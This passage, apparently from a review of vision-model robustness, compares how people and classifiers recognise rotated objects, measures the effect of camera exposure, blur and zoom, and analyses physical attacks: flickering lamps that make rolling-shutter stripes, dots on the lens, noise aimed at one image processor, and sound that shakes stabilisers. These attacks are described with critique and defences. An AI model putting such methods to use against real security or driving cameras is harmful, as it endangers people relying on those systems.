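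Ollikka and colleagues replaced this judgement with an experiment on 24 people. They chose 51 objects that EfficientNet recognised when upright, and made 180 pictures of each in random rotations. For each object, they kept one rotated picture that EfficientNet got right and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet got every rotation right for six objects, so the final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that it recognised and 45 that it didn't.

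Half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern of coloured squares followed immediately, to stop participants from processing the image further. They then chose between the right name and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. Later they saw the same pictures with no time limit and took two seconds on average. Five image classifiers and seven vision-language models answered the same questions.

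| | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognized objects in unusual poses as well as upright ones. When they saw the images for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell by 8 points on upright objects and 29 points on rotated ones, which brought their performance close to that of the classifiers.

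Using EfficientNet to pick the poses raises the same problem as ImageNet-A. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on rotated objects that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others, so they shared many of its errors. Ollikka's group reported that EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses, but its failures made up nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test. Weighting the two scores by how often each kind of pose occurs gives 0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2%, or about 76%. With this rough correction, the classifiers are nine points closer to people but still more than 20 points behind.

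The group also checked whether people at 40 milliseconds and the classifiers failed on the same pictures. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree by luck on 58% of pictures, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. The usual measure removes that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

If the two viewers agreed on 79% of pictures, κ would be (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The classifiers' errors matched one another much better than they matched people's. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher in one picture for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people got it right. People tended to confuse a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the classifiers didn't. Ollikka's group suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details.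 That explanation is based on a few examples, and nobody varied structure and detail separately.

People's improvement with longer viewing suggests that they recognise a rotated object in more than one step. Earlier research indicates that signals pass mostly in one direction through the brain's visual areas for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, after which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Ordinary image classifiers lack this feedback, since each picture passes through them once. In people, the flickering pattern may have cut off the feedback after 40 milliseconds of viewing but not after 150. But people may just need longer to gather enough detail from a difficult picture, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Eye movements take too long to account for the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, but they may contribute to the improvement beyond that.

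One weakness of the comparison with unlimited time is that participants had always seen each picture once before, and the two names were on the screen from the start. Ollikka's group expected this to matter little because the task was so easy without a time limit. A second look can't explain the difference between 40 and 150 milliseconds, since both groups of participants were seeing the pictures for the first time.

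### What still holds for newer models

The finding about people and time still holds because it doesn't depend on any model. The claim that machines in general do worse than people on unusual poses was already too broad in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 nearly matched the participants.

Nobody seems to have repeated Ollikka's test with models from 2025 or 2026. *AdaLoop* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tests current models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including transformed shapes, folded paper and views of 3D objects. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of a set from outside the standard range. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The models' scores differ widely, as they did in Ollikka's test, but solving these puzzles is a different task from recognising an object, such as a chair, from an unusual angle.

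*PoseBench* (2026) examines the representations of 31 vision models and finds that most contain information about an object's pose, even without explicit training in 3D. So discarding pose altogether can't explain these models' errors. The paper doesn't measure whether the models name objects correctly.

### Error rates and worst cases

Researchers can use ObjectNet to measure a model's error rate, which they can't do by searching for failures. If a model labels 80% of the 18,574 pictures in the shared categories correctly, the margin of error from sampling is about ±0.6 points. But the rate applies to household objects in randomly chosen rotations, whereas a domestic robot would mostly see chairs standing upright. ImageNet-A can't provide such a rate because its makers removed nearly all the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

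Neither collection shows a model's worst-case accuracy, meaning the share of objects it classifies correctly in every view. ObjectNet's rooms, camera positions and rotations allow 600 combinations, but it has only about 160 pictures of each kind of object, spread across many different objects. If a model misclassifies one chair in five from every side and always gets the rest right, its accuracy is about 80% on random photographs and 80% in the worst case. If it instead misclassifies every chair from a fifth of all sides, it still scores about 80% on random photographs, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Distinguishing these cases requires many views of the same chair.

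## Exposure, blur and zoom: errors caused by camera settings

ObjectNet's contributors let their phones set exposure and focus, but these settings can also cause errors. A classifier can recognise an object in one photograph and miss it in the next when only the camera's settings have changed.

### How a camera makes an image

Light enters the camera through the aperture, an opening of adjustable width. A lens directs the light onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light during the exposure time and turns it into an electrical signal. The camera amplifies the signal by a factor called the gain, which photographers set as an ISO number. A processor then reduces noise, corrects colours and saves each value on a scale from 0 to 255.

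Doubling the exposure time doubles the light. *Efficient Camera Exposure Control for Visual Odometry via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the exposure time t and the gain g, in decibels, in one formula:

exposure = t × 10^(g/20)

Adding six decibels of gain also doubles the result, because 10^0.3 is about 2, but it makes the picture grainier. Gain multiplies what the sensor has already collected, including random error. If a cell collects 10,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by the square root of that, 100, or 1%. With an average of 100 photons, it varies by 10, or 10%, and gain can't reduce that percentage.

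Too much light also destroys detail. Suppose four neighbouring cells give the values 60, 100, 150 and 200. Doubling the exposure time would give 120, 200, 300 and 400, which the camera would save as 120, 200, 255 and 255 (ignoring the brightness curve that most cameras apply). Halving the saved values afterwards doesn't restore the difference between the last two.

A long exposure blurs anything that moves. An object moving sideways at 10 m/s covers 0.1 metres in 1/100 of a second. Its smear in the picture is

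focal length × distance moved / distance from camera = 1,000 × 0.1 / 20 = 5 pixels

for an object 20 metres away and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The focal length is roughly the distance between lens and sensor, here measured in pixel widths. An exposure of 1/1,000 of a second would cut the smear to half a pixel but also cut the light to a tenth.

Opening the aperture lets in more light without lengthening the exposure. But a lens focuses sharply at only one distance. Points nearer or further away blur into small discs, which grow as the aperture widens.

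### Photographing the same picture 27 ways

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how much these settings affect classifiers. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a screen in a dark room, photographed the screen with a digital camera, and cropped each photograph to the displayed picture. The collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

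The test used 1,000 pictures and combined three ISO numbers (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). Each picture was photographed with all 27 combinations, plus five shots with automatic exposure, first with two ceiling lamps on and again with them off. Light falls with the square of the f-number, so the brightest combination has about 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest (64 × 250 × 10.24).

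| Classifier | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, large | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the lamps on, ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of the photographs correctly at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. The figures for the best settings are somewhat inflated because the group picked those settings after seeing the results.

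Eight of the eleven models did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. This is surprising, since many of the 27 manual settings are clearly unsuitable. One possible reason, which the group didn't test, is that the camera based its exposure on more than just the screen, while the classifier received only the cropped picture. Automatic exposure did handle lighting changes well. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, compared with up to 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting.

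Training on digital imitations of these effects was a poor substitute for training on the real ones. When Baek and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with two popular methods of distorting pictures in software, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on digitally damaged pictures but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. In a simpler set-up without those distortions, replacing half of the training pictures with re-photographed ones raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%.

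### Choosing the setting for the model

A follow-up by Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, describes Lens, a method that picks camera settings with the help of the classifier. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the classifier labels every shot, and Lens keeps the shot with the highest probability for any label:

chosen setting = the setting p with the largest value of max P(label | photograph taken with p)

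Lens needs no true labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. If the classifier labels three shots of a turtle "turtle" with 55% confidence, "turtle" with 84% and "mug" with 30%, Lens keeps the second. But if the classifier gave "mug" 90% on the third shot, Lens would keep that shot and the turtle would be misclassified.

Unlike most objects, a screen emits its own light, so the group also printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six lighting conditions to create ImageNet-ES Diverse. The last column below shows a single setting that the group chose for its average accuracy over all models and both sets of photographs.

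| Classifier | Screen, automatic | Screen, Lens | Prints, automatic | Prints, Lens | Prints, one fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| DINOv2, large | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% | 58.3% |

Lens beat automatic exposure by a wide margin, but on the prints it beat the fixed setting by only 1.5 points on average. On the screen pictures, the best setting in the 2024 results scored higher than Lens for all eleven models that appear in both papers. Most of the gain in these tests therefore seems to come from avoiding bad exposures rather than from adjusting to each picture. The fixed settings had an unfair advantage, though, because choosing them required the true labels. A camera that moves between sun and shade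 has no such labels, and there may be no single setting that works well in both.

Lens also needs time to take its photographs: 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings, 0.53 seconds for six chosen at random and 0.16 seconds for the 18 quickest. On the screen pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, hardly changed between these options, at 73.8%, 73.4% and 73.7% respectively. On the prints, it fell from 34.6% with all settings to 26.9% with the six random ones and 25.1% with the 18 quickest, still about twice the 13.1% it reached with automatic exposure. The quickest shots are too dark for prints, and ResNet-18 scored 2.9% when the choice was limited to the nine exposures of 1/1,000 of a second.

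Even 0.16 seconds is long in traffic, because the object in the earlier example would move 1.6 metres in that time, or 80 pixels across the picture. Baek and colleagues accept that fast-changing scenes would need a version with only one or two shots. *ADEPT* (2026) describes an alternative for robots, designed for depth estimation rather than classification. It scores the current picture and uses recent scores to choose the next exposure and gain, so the camera doesn't have to photograph the same view repeatedly.

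For scenes that stay still, using several shots works better than choosing one. The method in *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shots whose internal representations most resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, makes edited copies of each, discards the copies on which the model is unsure, and takes a vote among the model's predictions on the rest. A CLIP model that scored 87.6% on the original pictures scored 48.98% on the screen set with automatic exposure, 82.45% with Lens and 87.85% with this method. On the prints, the same three approaches scored 37.65%, 61.13% and 67.28%. Varying the brightness and colour of automatic shots in software didn't help. The paper suggests using the method for fixed security cameras, inspection and surgery.

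These results all come from one laboratory's photographs, and the comparison with automatic exposure may not hold elsewhere. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) reports a new set of photographs modelled on ImageNet-ES Diverse, in which Lens lost its advantage over automatic exposure. The paper notes that the picture often looks dark in the original set's automatic shots, and lists the printing, the camera and the way it measures light as possible causes. The very low scores for automatic exposure may therefore partly reflect that set-up.

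A test in harsh lighting supports choosing camera settings to suit the model. *Making the Flow Glow* (2024) tested a robot's object detector with a real camera. The detector found 45 objects correctly with the camera's default settings and 42 with automatic exposure and colour balance. With two methods that adjust the settings to make the picture more like the training data, it found 71 and 114.

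### Does a good photograph for people suit a model?

Baek and colleagues noticed that some of the camera settings where ResNet-50 did best produced pictures so pale that people would struggle to make them out, while some of the settings where it did worst produced clearer pictures. In the follow-up, a ResNet-50 trained on distorted pictures scored 63.9% to 66.5% on the photographs that Lens selected under three of the lighting conditions, many of which were very dark or very bright. It scored 20% to 48.6% on photographs taken with automatic exposure or a setting that suits people. But the papers show only example photographs and don't report how many of the full set people could identify.

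A photograph that looks good to a person therefore may not suit a model. Human judgment is still a reasonable starting point, because classifiers learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take and publish. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the original pictures than at any fixed setting, and Im's group got better results by choosing shots that resembled ImageNet pictures than by choosing those the model was most confident about. When a person and a model need different exposures, a camera could save one picture for each.

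### Searching for blur that misleads

An attacker can also look for a camera effect that causes an error. In *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish digital attacks, which edit an image after capture, from physical attacks, which alter the input before capture. Most of the evidence on misleading blur comes from digital attacks.

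Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, start from a sharp picture and imitate motion blur:

1. One program separates the main object from the background.
2. Another moves each of them along a straight line and keeps up to 15 copies along the way.
3. It blends the copies, giving each a weight. The weights add up to 1.
4. It follows the gradient to adjust the weights and both movements so that the classifier's loss rises.

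Real blur from steady movement has equal weights. If a white dot of value 200 crosses five pixels, each pixel ends up at 40. The search can produce weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which give 120, 20, 20, 20 and 20, a streak that steady movement can't produce. It can also move the object by up to 40% of the picture's width, or about 120 pixels in a picture 299 pixels wide. At the speed and distance in the earlier example, that would take an exposure of about a quarter of a second.

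This simulated blur made Inception v3 misclassify 65.6% of pictures, compared with 34.7% for a strong uniform blur that involved no search. Blurring only the background caused more errors (30.9%) than blurring only the object (21.0%), perhaps because the classifier relies partly on the surroundings.

To test more realistic blur, Guo and colleagues set all the weights equal and gave object and background the same movement, as when the camera moves. They then moved a virtual camera past cars in a simulator along the lines they had computed, and averaged the pictures it took on the way. The averaged pictures misled Inception v3 for 85.3% of the cars, but three other networks for only 9.7% to 14.6%. They don't report how often random movements of the same length would have misled Inception v3, so it isn't clear how much the search helped.

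The test with a real camera was only preliminary. The researchers photographed a cup with a phone while moving it in the computed direction, adjusting the distance by trial, and Inception v3 mislabelled the blurred photograph. This shows that such blur can occur in a real photograph, but not how often it does. Software that removes blur also helped less against this blur. One program cut errors from ordinary simulated motion blur by more than half, but removed a smaller share of the errors from adversarial blur.

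### Zooming in and out

A longer focal length enlarges the object and narrows the view. *Adversarial Zoom Lens* (Hu and Shi, 2022) presents AdvZL, a method that searches over this setting alone. It tries a series of zoom levels and keeps the one at which the classifier gives the true label the lowest probability, so it needs only query access.

Their larger test simulated zoom by cropping and enlarging pictures. They tested six older classifiers, each on 1,000 ImageNet pictures it had labelled correctly. The search misled ResNet-50 on 33.7% of its pictures and AlexNet on 51.0%. As with rotation, the errors came and went. As the crop tightened, the label for one snail changed from "isopod" to "snail", back to "isopod", back to "snail" and then to "leaf beetle". Strong cropping can remove the parts that identify an object, so people might have got some of these pictures wrong too.

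Hu and Shi also photographed a street sign with an iPhone 6s from 6, 9 and 12 metres away, at three angles each. That phone's lens has a fixed focal length, so the enlargement presumably came from cropping in software. Their table of ResNet-50's predictions supports a much narrower claim than the 100% success rate they report within a certain range of distances and angles.

| Zoom | Correct at 6 m, out of three angles | Correct at 9 m | Correct at 12 m |
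|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0× | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2× | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5× | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Fang's group list three conditions for an adversarial attack, one of which is that the model labels the unaltered picture correctly. ResNet-50 was wrong at 9 and 12 metres without any zoom, so only the three positions at 6 metres meet that condition. Zooming out to 0.8× changed the label at all three. Zooming in never caused an error at 6 metres, and it corrected the errors at the longer distances.

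The sign's size in the picture probably explains most of this. At 9 metres with 1.5× zoom, the sign is as large as at 6 metres without zoom. When the sign is small, the background fills most of the frame, and ResNet-50's most common wrong answer was "lakeside", which may have been a fair description of the scene. A car's detector would first put a box around the sign, as discussed for the 2017 stop signs, so its errors could be quite different. Hu and Shi say they could not try the attack in a car.

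### Newer models

The models in the first ImageNet-ES tests date from 2023 or earlier. Their results suggest that more training data helps. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points on the screen pictures, while the large DINOv2 lost only 10. But the same DINOv2 lost 32 points on the prints. Encoders like these also record how a picture was taken. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that a simple classifier could identify the camera settings of ImageNet-ES pictures from the encoders' representations far more often than by chance, partly because the settings differ so much.

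The nearest evidence for vision-language models from 2026 comes from edited images. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about scientific figures. Reducing the contrast lowered their quality scores by 4 to 7 points, and adding noise made almost no difference, but rotating the figure lowered the scores by 19.4 points on average. A low-contrast chart still contains all its lines and labels, so this test doesn't show how the models would handle a photograph in which the camera failed to record the detail.

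Users also cannot rely on a model to identify which setting to correct. In *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026), GPT-4o classified 77% of low-resolution pictures and 73% of pictures with colour faults as "blurred".

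## Interfering with the shutter, the lens and the image processor

An attacker can make a camera produce a misleading picture without touching the object, by using flickering light, putting a sticker on the lens, tampering with the data inside the camera or disturbing the camera with sound. Some of these attacks use a pattern computed for one particular model, so they are close to pixel noise. Others take only a few numbers to describe, such as the width and spacing of stripes, and are transformations in the usual sense.

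### Why flickering light leaves stripes

Most phones, webcams and security cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another instead of all at once. Row y starts collecting light at

start of row y = t₀ + (y − 1) · tᵣ

where t₀ is the start of the first row and tᵣ the delay between rows. Each row then collects light for the same exposure time.

In a camera with 1,000 rows that records 25 pictures a second, each row starts its exposure 1/(25 × 1,000) of a second, or 40 microseconds, after the row before it. If each exposure lasts 1/2,000 of a second (500 microseconds) and a lamp flashes once for 200 microseconds, the flash overlaps the exposure of every row that starts within a span of 500 + 200 = 700 microseconds. That is 17 or 18 rows, so the picture has a narrow bright stripe.

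With an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the same flash reaches about 505 rows, or half the picture. It lasts only 1% of each row's exposure, compared with up to 40% before, so the stripe becomes a broad, faint band.

People don't see the stripes, because a lamp that flickers fast enough looks steady. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, note that dimmed LED lamps, which often switch on and off rapidly, can cause such stripes by accident.

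### A lamp that turns a mug into perfume

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used a flickering lamp to produce a chosen wrong label. They computed the flicker for ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, which required the network's weights and the camera's row timing and exposure. Their model of the picture is simple:

brightness of a pixel in row y = A + B · g(y)

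A is the brightness from the other light in the room, B is what the lamp would add at full power, and g(y) is the lamp's average power during that row's exposure, from 0 to 1. If A is 85, B is 75 and the lamp is on for half the exposure, the pixel's value is 85 + 0.5 × 75, or about 122 (ignoring the camera's brightness curve).

The attacker doesn't know when the camera will start a picture, so the stripes may appear at any height. Sayles and colleagues therefore used the same averaging method as Athalye's group had for the turtle, applying it to random stripe positions, views and colour errors. Stripes can only tint whole rows, which isn't enough to produce every label, so the group first looked for labels that were easy to produce. In simulation, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 99% of cases, but labelled a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%.

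The group then photographed a real mug with a phone from various angles and distances. Without the flicker, ResNet-101 labelled every photograph correctly. With it, the network labelled 84% of the photographs "perfume" at an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second and 72% at 1/750. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second and weakened as the other light in the room became stronger relative to the lamp. The paper doesn't give the attack's range in metres, but in simulation the attack kept working until the object filled a tenth of the picture or less.

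Sayles's group imagine an attacker taking over an LED bulb in a home to deceive a security camera or smart doorbell. But a camera normally lengthens its exposure in a dim room, and the attack fails at long exposures. The physical tests used fixed exposures, so they don't show how often a camera on automatic would use one short enough for the attack to work. The bulb would have to outshine the room's other light and be bright enough to keep the exposure short.

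### Stripes that hide cars and pedestrians

Köhler's group aimed modulated light directly at the camera. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens, but no access to the camera's pictures or the model that processes them. The camera's data sheet helps the attacker predict how wide the stripes will be. Without seeing the pictures, the attacker can't place a stripe on a particular object, so the aim is only to make the detector less reliable. The stripes aren't computed for any model, so this attack resembles pixel noise much less than the flickering-lamp attack does.

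The group placed a printed street scene in front of eight cameras, ranging from cheap home models to a semi-professional surveillance camera. They produced stripes in the images from all seven cameras that had a rolling shutter. The eighth camera had a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, and its images showed no stripes.

To measure the effect on detectors, they recorded stripes in a closed, nearly dark set-up and overlaid them on driving and surveillance videos. They counted an object as hidden if the detector drew a box round it in the original frame but no closely matching box in the striped frame. The paper's main reported figure is that stripes hid up to 75% of objects from SSD, a detector built for speed, but its detailed results go up to 90% for SSD and 65% for Faster R-CNN, a slower detector. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same area,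 especially when the objects were small.

These figures assume that the detector's output on the original frames is correct, so losing a false detection also counts as hiding an object. Overlaying the stripes also leaves out how the camera might react, such as by changing its exposure or focus. The tests show that real cameras record the stripes and that such stripes disturb detectors, but not how far away the attack would work on a road. Köhler and colleagues note that the attack is limited in dim light, where the long exposure smears the stripes together, and in bright light, where a weak source may not show up.

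### Detecting the stripes

A global shutter removes the stripes but not the extra light, which then brightens the whole picture. This is ordinary blinding, which is much easier to notice. Köhler's group tested a simple check that raises an alarm if successive frames differ too much. With the threshold set so that normal video never triggered it, the check caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks in the hardest setting.

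Replacing the cameras in existing products is expensive, so the group also built a software defence. They added a small network to the first layer of the object detector and trained it to recognise stripes. Four versions of this network correctly classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames and increased computing time by at most about 1.4%.

Even this accuracy could cause frequent false alarms in continuous video. The version with the most false alarms raised 11 in 3,560 test frames, which is about one every 13 seconds at 25 frames a second. The true rate is higher, because some of those frames had stripes and so couldn't produce a false alarm. Another version raised none. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row might reduce false alarms. All the stripes in the training and test sets came from one camera model, so the accuracy may be lower on others.

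The classifiers and detectors in both studies are several years old. A newer model behind the same camera would receive images with the same stripes, but we can't predict from these results how it would label them.

### Dots on the lens

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker with a few small printed dots over a camera's lens. The attacker has to reach the lens and, in this version, know the classifier's weights. One sticker then affects every picture the camera takes, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the objects in view.

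A dot on the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a large, faint spot. For each pixel, the spot mixes the original value with the colour of the dot:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · dot colour

If α is 0.3, a pixel with value 200 under a dot with value 50 becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. α is largest at the centre of the spot and falls towards the edge. Shrinking the dot below a certain size makes the spot fainter but no smaller, so a sticker can't reproduce the fine grain of ordinary pixel noise.

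Li and colleagues measured how real dots look through the lens, then searched for positions and colours that would make the classifier mistake one kind of object for another. The computed pattern is very restricted, since six dots, each with two coordinates and a colour from a fixed list, take only 18 numbers to describe.

The physical test used video of a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug from different angles and distances, with five stickers and 1,000 frames for each. On average, ResNet-50 gave the chosen wrong label in 52% of the frames, another wrong label in 21% and the correct one in 27%. The highest success rate was 60.5%, for a street sign labelled "guitar pick", and the lowest was 42.7%, for a mug labelled "candle".

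The group reported no matching videos shot through a clean lens, and moving the camera alone would have caused some errors. But camera movement can hardly explain why the errors matched the labels chosen for the attack. In a digital test with ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 never labelled a keyboard "mouse" without the dots, but did so 36% of the time with six dots. The same dots lowered its accuracy on keyboards from 85% to 48%.

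Someone looking at the pictures would probably mistake the spots for dust. Li and colleagues proposed no countermeasure, but regularly inspecting and cleaning the lens would remove a sticker. Software might also find it by comparing many frames, because the spots stay in the same place while the scene changes. Later attacks use other materials. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a coloured film between the lens and the object, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes translucent stickers with raindrop-like patterns.

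### A pattern that misleads only one camera

Each cell of a typical colour sensor measures only one colour, so the camera's image processor fills in the other two. Different processors turn the same raw data into slightly different pictures. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, used those differences to compute noise that misleads a classifier when one processor produces the picture but not when others do.

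Their search makes this sum as small as possible:

loss for the chosen wrong label behind processor A + Σ loss for the original answer behind each other processor

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident of the wrong label for images from processor A. The second penalises any change in its answers for images from the other processors. The search needs gradients computed backwards through the processor, but the workings of commercial chips aren't public. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate each chip, using pairs of raw and finished pictures. They also needed the weights of the classifier, another ResNet-101.

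The tests covered two commercial chips and two simple software processors, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures displayed on a monitor and photographed. The noise made the classifier give the chosen wrong label for images from the targeted processor in 92.2% to 98.2% of cases, and it caused errors on images from the other processors in less than 5%. When the search for the noise left out the term that protects the other processors, noise aimed at one processor misled the classifier on images from another in 14.5% to 94.3% of cases, depending on the pair. The selectivity therefore comes mostly from the search, in which the attacker has to specify which processors to spare.

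The group added the noise to the raw file after the camera had captured the picture. The paper calls this a physical attack, but in every important respect it is pixel noise, computed one step earlier than usual. An attacker would need access to the data passing between the sensor and the processor, and anyone with that much access could do damage in simpler ways.

A second experiment came closer to a physical attack. The group added the noise to the pictures on the monitor and photographed them through two different lenses, using the same processor. About 90% of the pictures misled the classifier when photographed through the targeted lens, compared with fewer than 10% through the other. The camera stood on a tripod facing the centre of the screen, so the result doesn't show whether the attack works from other angles.

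Phan's group tested no defence, but they suggest designing the sensor, the processor and the model together. Based on their results, another possible defence is to process the same raw data in two ways and compare the labels. This should expose noise designed to work with only one kind of processing, but an attacker who knew about the check could try to design noise that works with both. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) proposes using the camera's processing as a defence against adversarial noise.

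### Sound that blurs the picture

Many cameras contain an image stabiliser. Motion sensors measure how the camera shakes, and the stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture to compensate. Each motion sensor contains a tiny mass that moves when the camera does. Sound at the right pitch can make this mass vibrate, so the motion sensor registers movement even though the camera is still. The stabiliser then tries to compensate and blurs the picture.

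*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker could use this against the object detectors in cars. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to study, the detector's outputs with their probabilities, and a loudspeaker near the target camera or on the car, but doesn't need the detector's weights. The attacker searches for a type and amount of blur that causes an error. As in a search over rotations, this means adjusting a few numbers rather than computing a pattern of pixels.

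In preliminary examples, the group blurred driving photographs with ordinary editing software. The detector no longer detected one car, identified an empty patch of road as a person, and labelled another car a bottle. The paper reports that the attack worked against four research detectors and the one in Apollo, a commercial driving system. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack's success rate as nearly 100%.

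The formulas in *Poltergeist* show which false movements matter:

straight blur = focal length × acceleration × exposure² / (2 × distance)
rotation of the picture = turning speed × exposure

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels photographs an object 20 metres away, using an exposure of 1/100 of a second. A false acceleration of 10 m/s² gives a blur of 1,000 × 10 × 0.0001 / 40, or 0.025 pixels, which is too little to see. A false rotation of 57 degrees a second turns the picture by 0.57 degrees during the exposure and smears a point 500 pixels from the centre over about 5 pixels. By these formulas, false rotation is a much greater danger than false acceleration for distant objects. Bright daylight allows shorter exposures, which reduce both kinds of blur, so the attack should be harder then.

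Villavicencio-Garduño's group tested how sound affects a commercial webcam whose images are processed by YOLO11, a 2024 object detector. The webcam has no stabiliser, so the sound had to shake other parts of the camera, probably the lightweight lens assembly that moves to focus. The group displayed 100 photographs on a monitor and filmed each while playing low tones. At the most harmful pitches, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%.

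These effects are much smaller than those claimed for *Poltergeist*, and the measure doesn't directly count missed objects. The group defined the detection rate as the share of the detector's outputs with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object the detector misses completely may leave the rate unchanged. They argue that low tones could work over long distances, but they fixed the camera rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the test doesn't show that sound travelling through the air would have the same effect.

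They blame the lack of damping in ordinary cameras and call for new designs for security uses, but they tested no remedy. In cameras with a stabiliser, software could compare the movement the sensors measure with the movement of the background between frames. A large mismatch would suggest interference or a faulty sensor.

*TPatch* (2024) uses a printed pattern computed to mislead the model only when the picture has a particular blur, which the attacker triggers with sound. This attack borders on pixel noise. The patch would be hard to find by inspection, because the model may not make the error when the camera is undisturbed.

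### What each attack needs and what could reveal it

| Interference | Access needed | Realism of the test | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering lamp (Sayles and colleagues) | Light on the object, model's weights, camera's timing | Real photographs at fixed exposures | Flicker invisible to people, but stripes visible in the picture |
| Light aimed at the camera (Köhler and colleagues) | Line of sight to the lens | Real stripes, overlaid on video to test detectors | Stripes visible, and software found nearly all of them |
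| Dots on the lens (Li and colleagues) | Touching the lens, model's weights | Real videos of three kinds of object | Looks like dust, but inspection would find it |
| Noise for one processor (Phan and colleagues) | Raw file, model's weights, examples of the processor's output | Real chips, but noise added to the file | Hard to see, but a second processor may give another label |
| Low tones (Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues) | Loudspeaker near the camera | Real webcam, fixed to the loudspeaker | Audible nearby, with blur that could pass for ordinary shake |

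An attacker who can touch a lens could also paint over it, and one who can shine a light into it could blind the camera. Subtler methods are useful only if they go unnoticed, so a defence that reliably detects interference removes most of their advantage, even if it can't restore the picture.

A second sensor can reveal that a camera has gone wrong, but it doesn't automatically protect a car, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They tested five systems that combine a camera with radar to detect objects or estimate distances. Using recorded driving data, they simulated eight camera disturbances, including blurs modelled on *Poltergeist* and the distortion from an extra lens, and three radar disturbances, but never disturbed both sensors at once.

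Moderate disturbances of the camera made both tasks much less accurate, even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar did less harm, especially to object detection. Zhou's group attribute this difference to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera's detailed picture and their filtering of the sparser radar data. They recommend that future systems estimate how reliable each sensor is, check whether the sensors agree, and switch to a safe fallback if one fails badly. Several of the simulated blurs imitate dust or dirt on the lens, so these weaknesses could also affect cars that are not under attack.

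## Whether an error found on one model recurs on another

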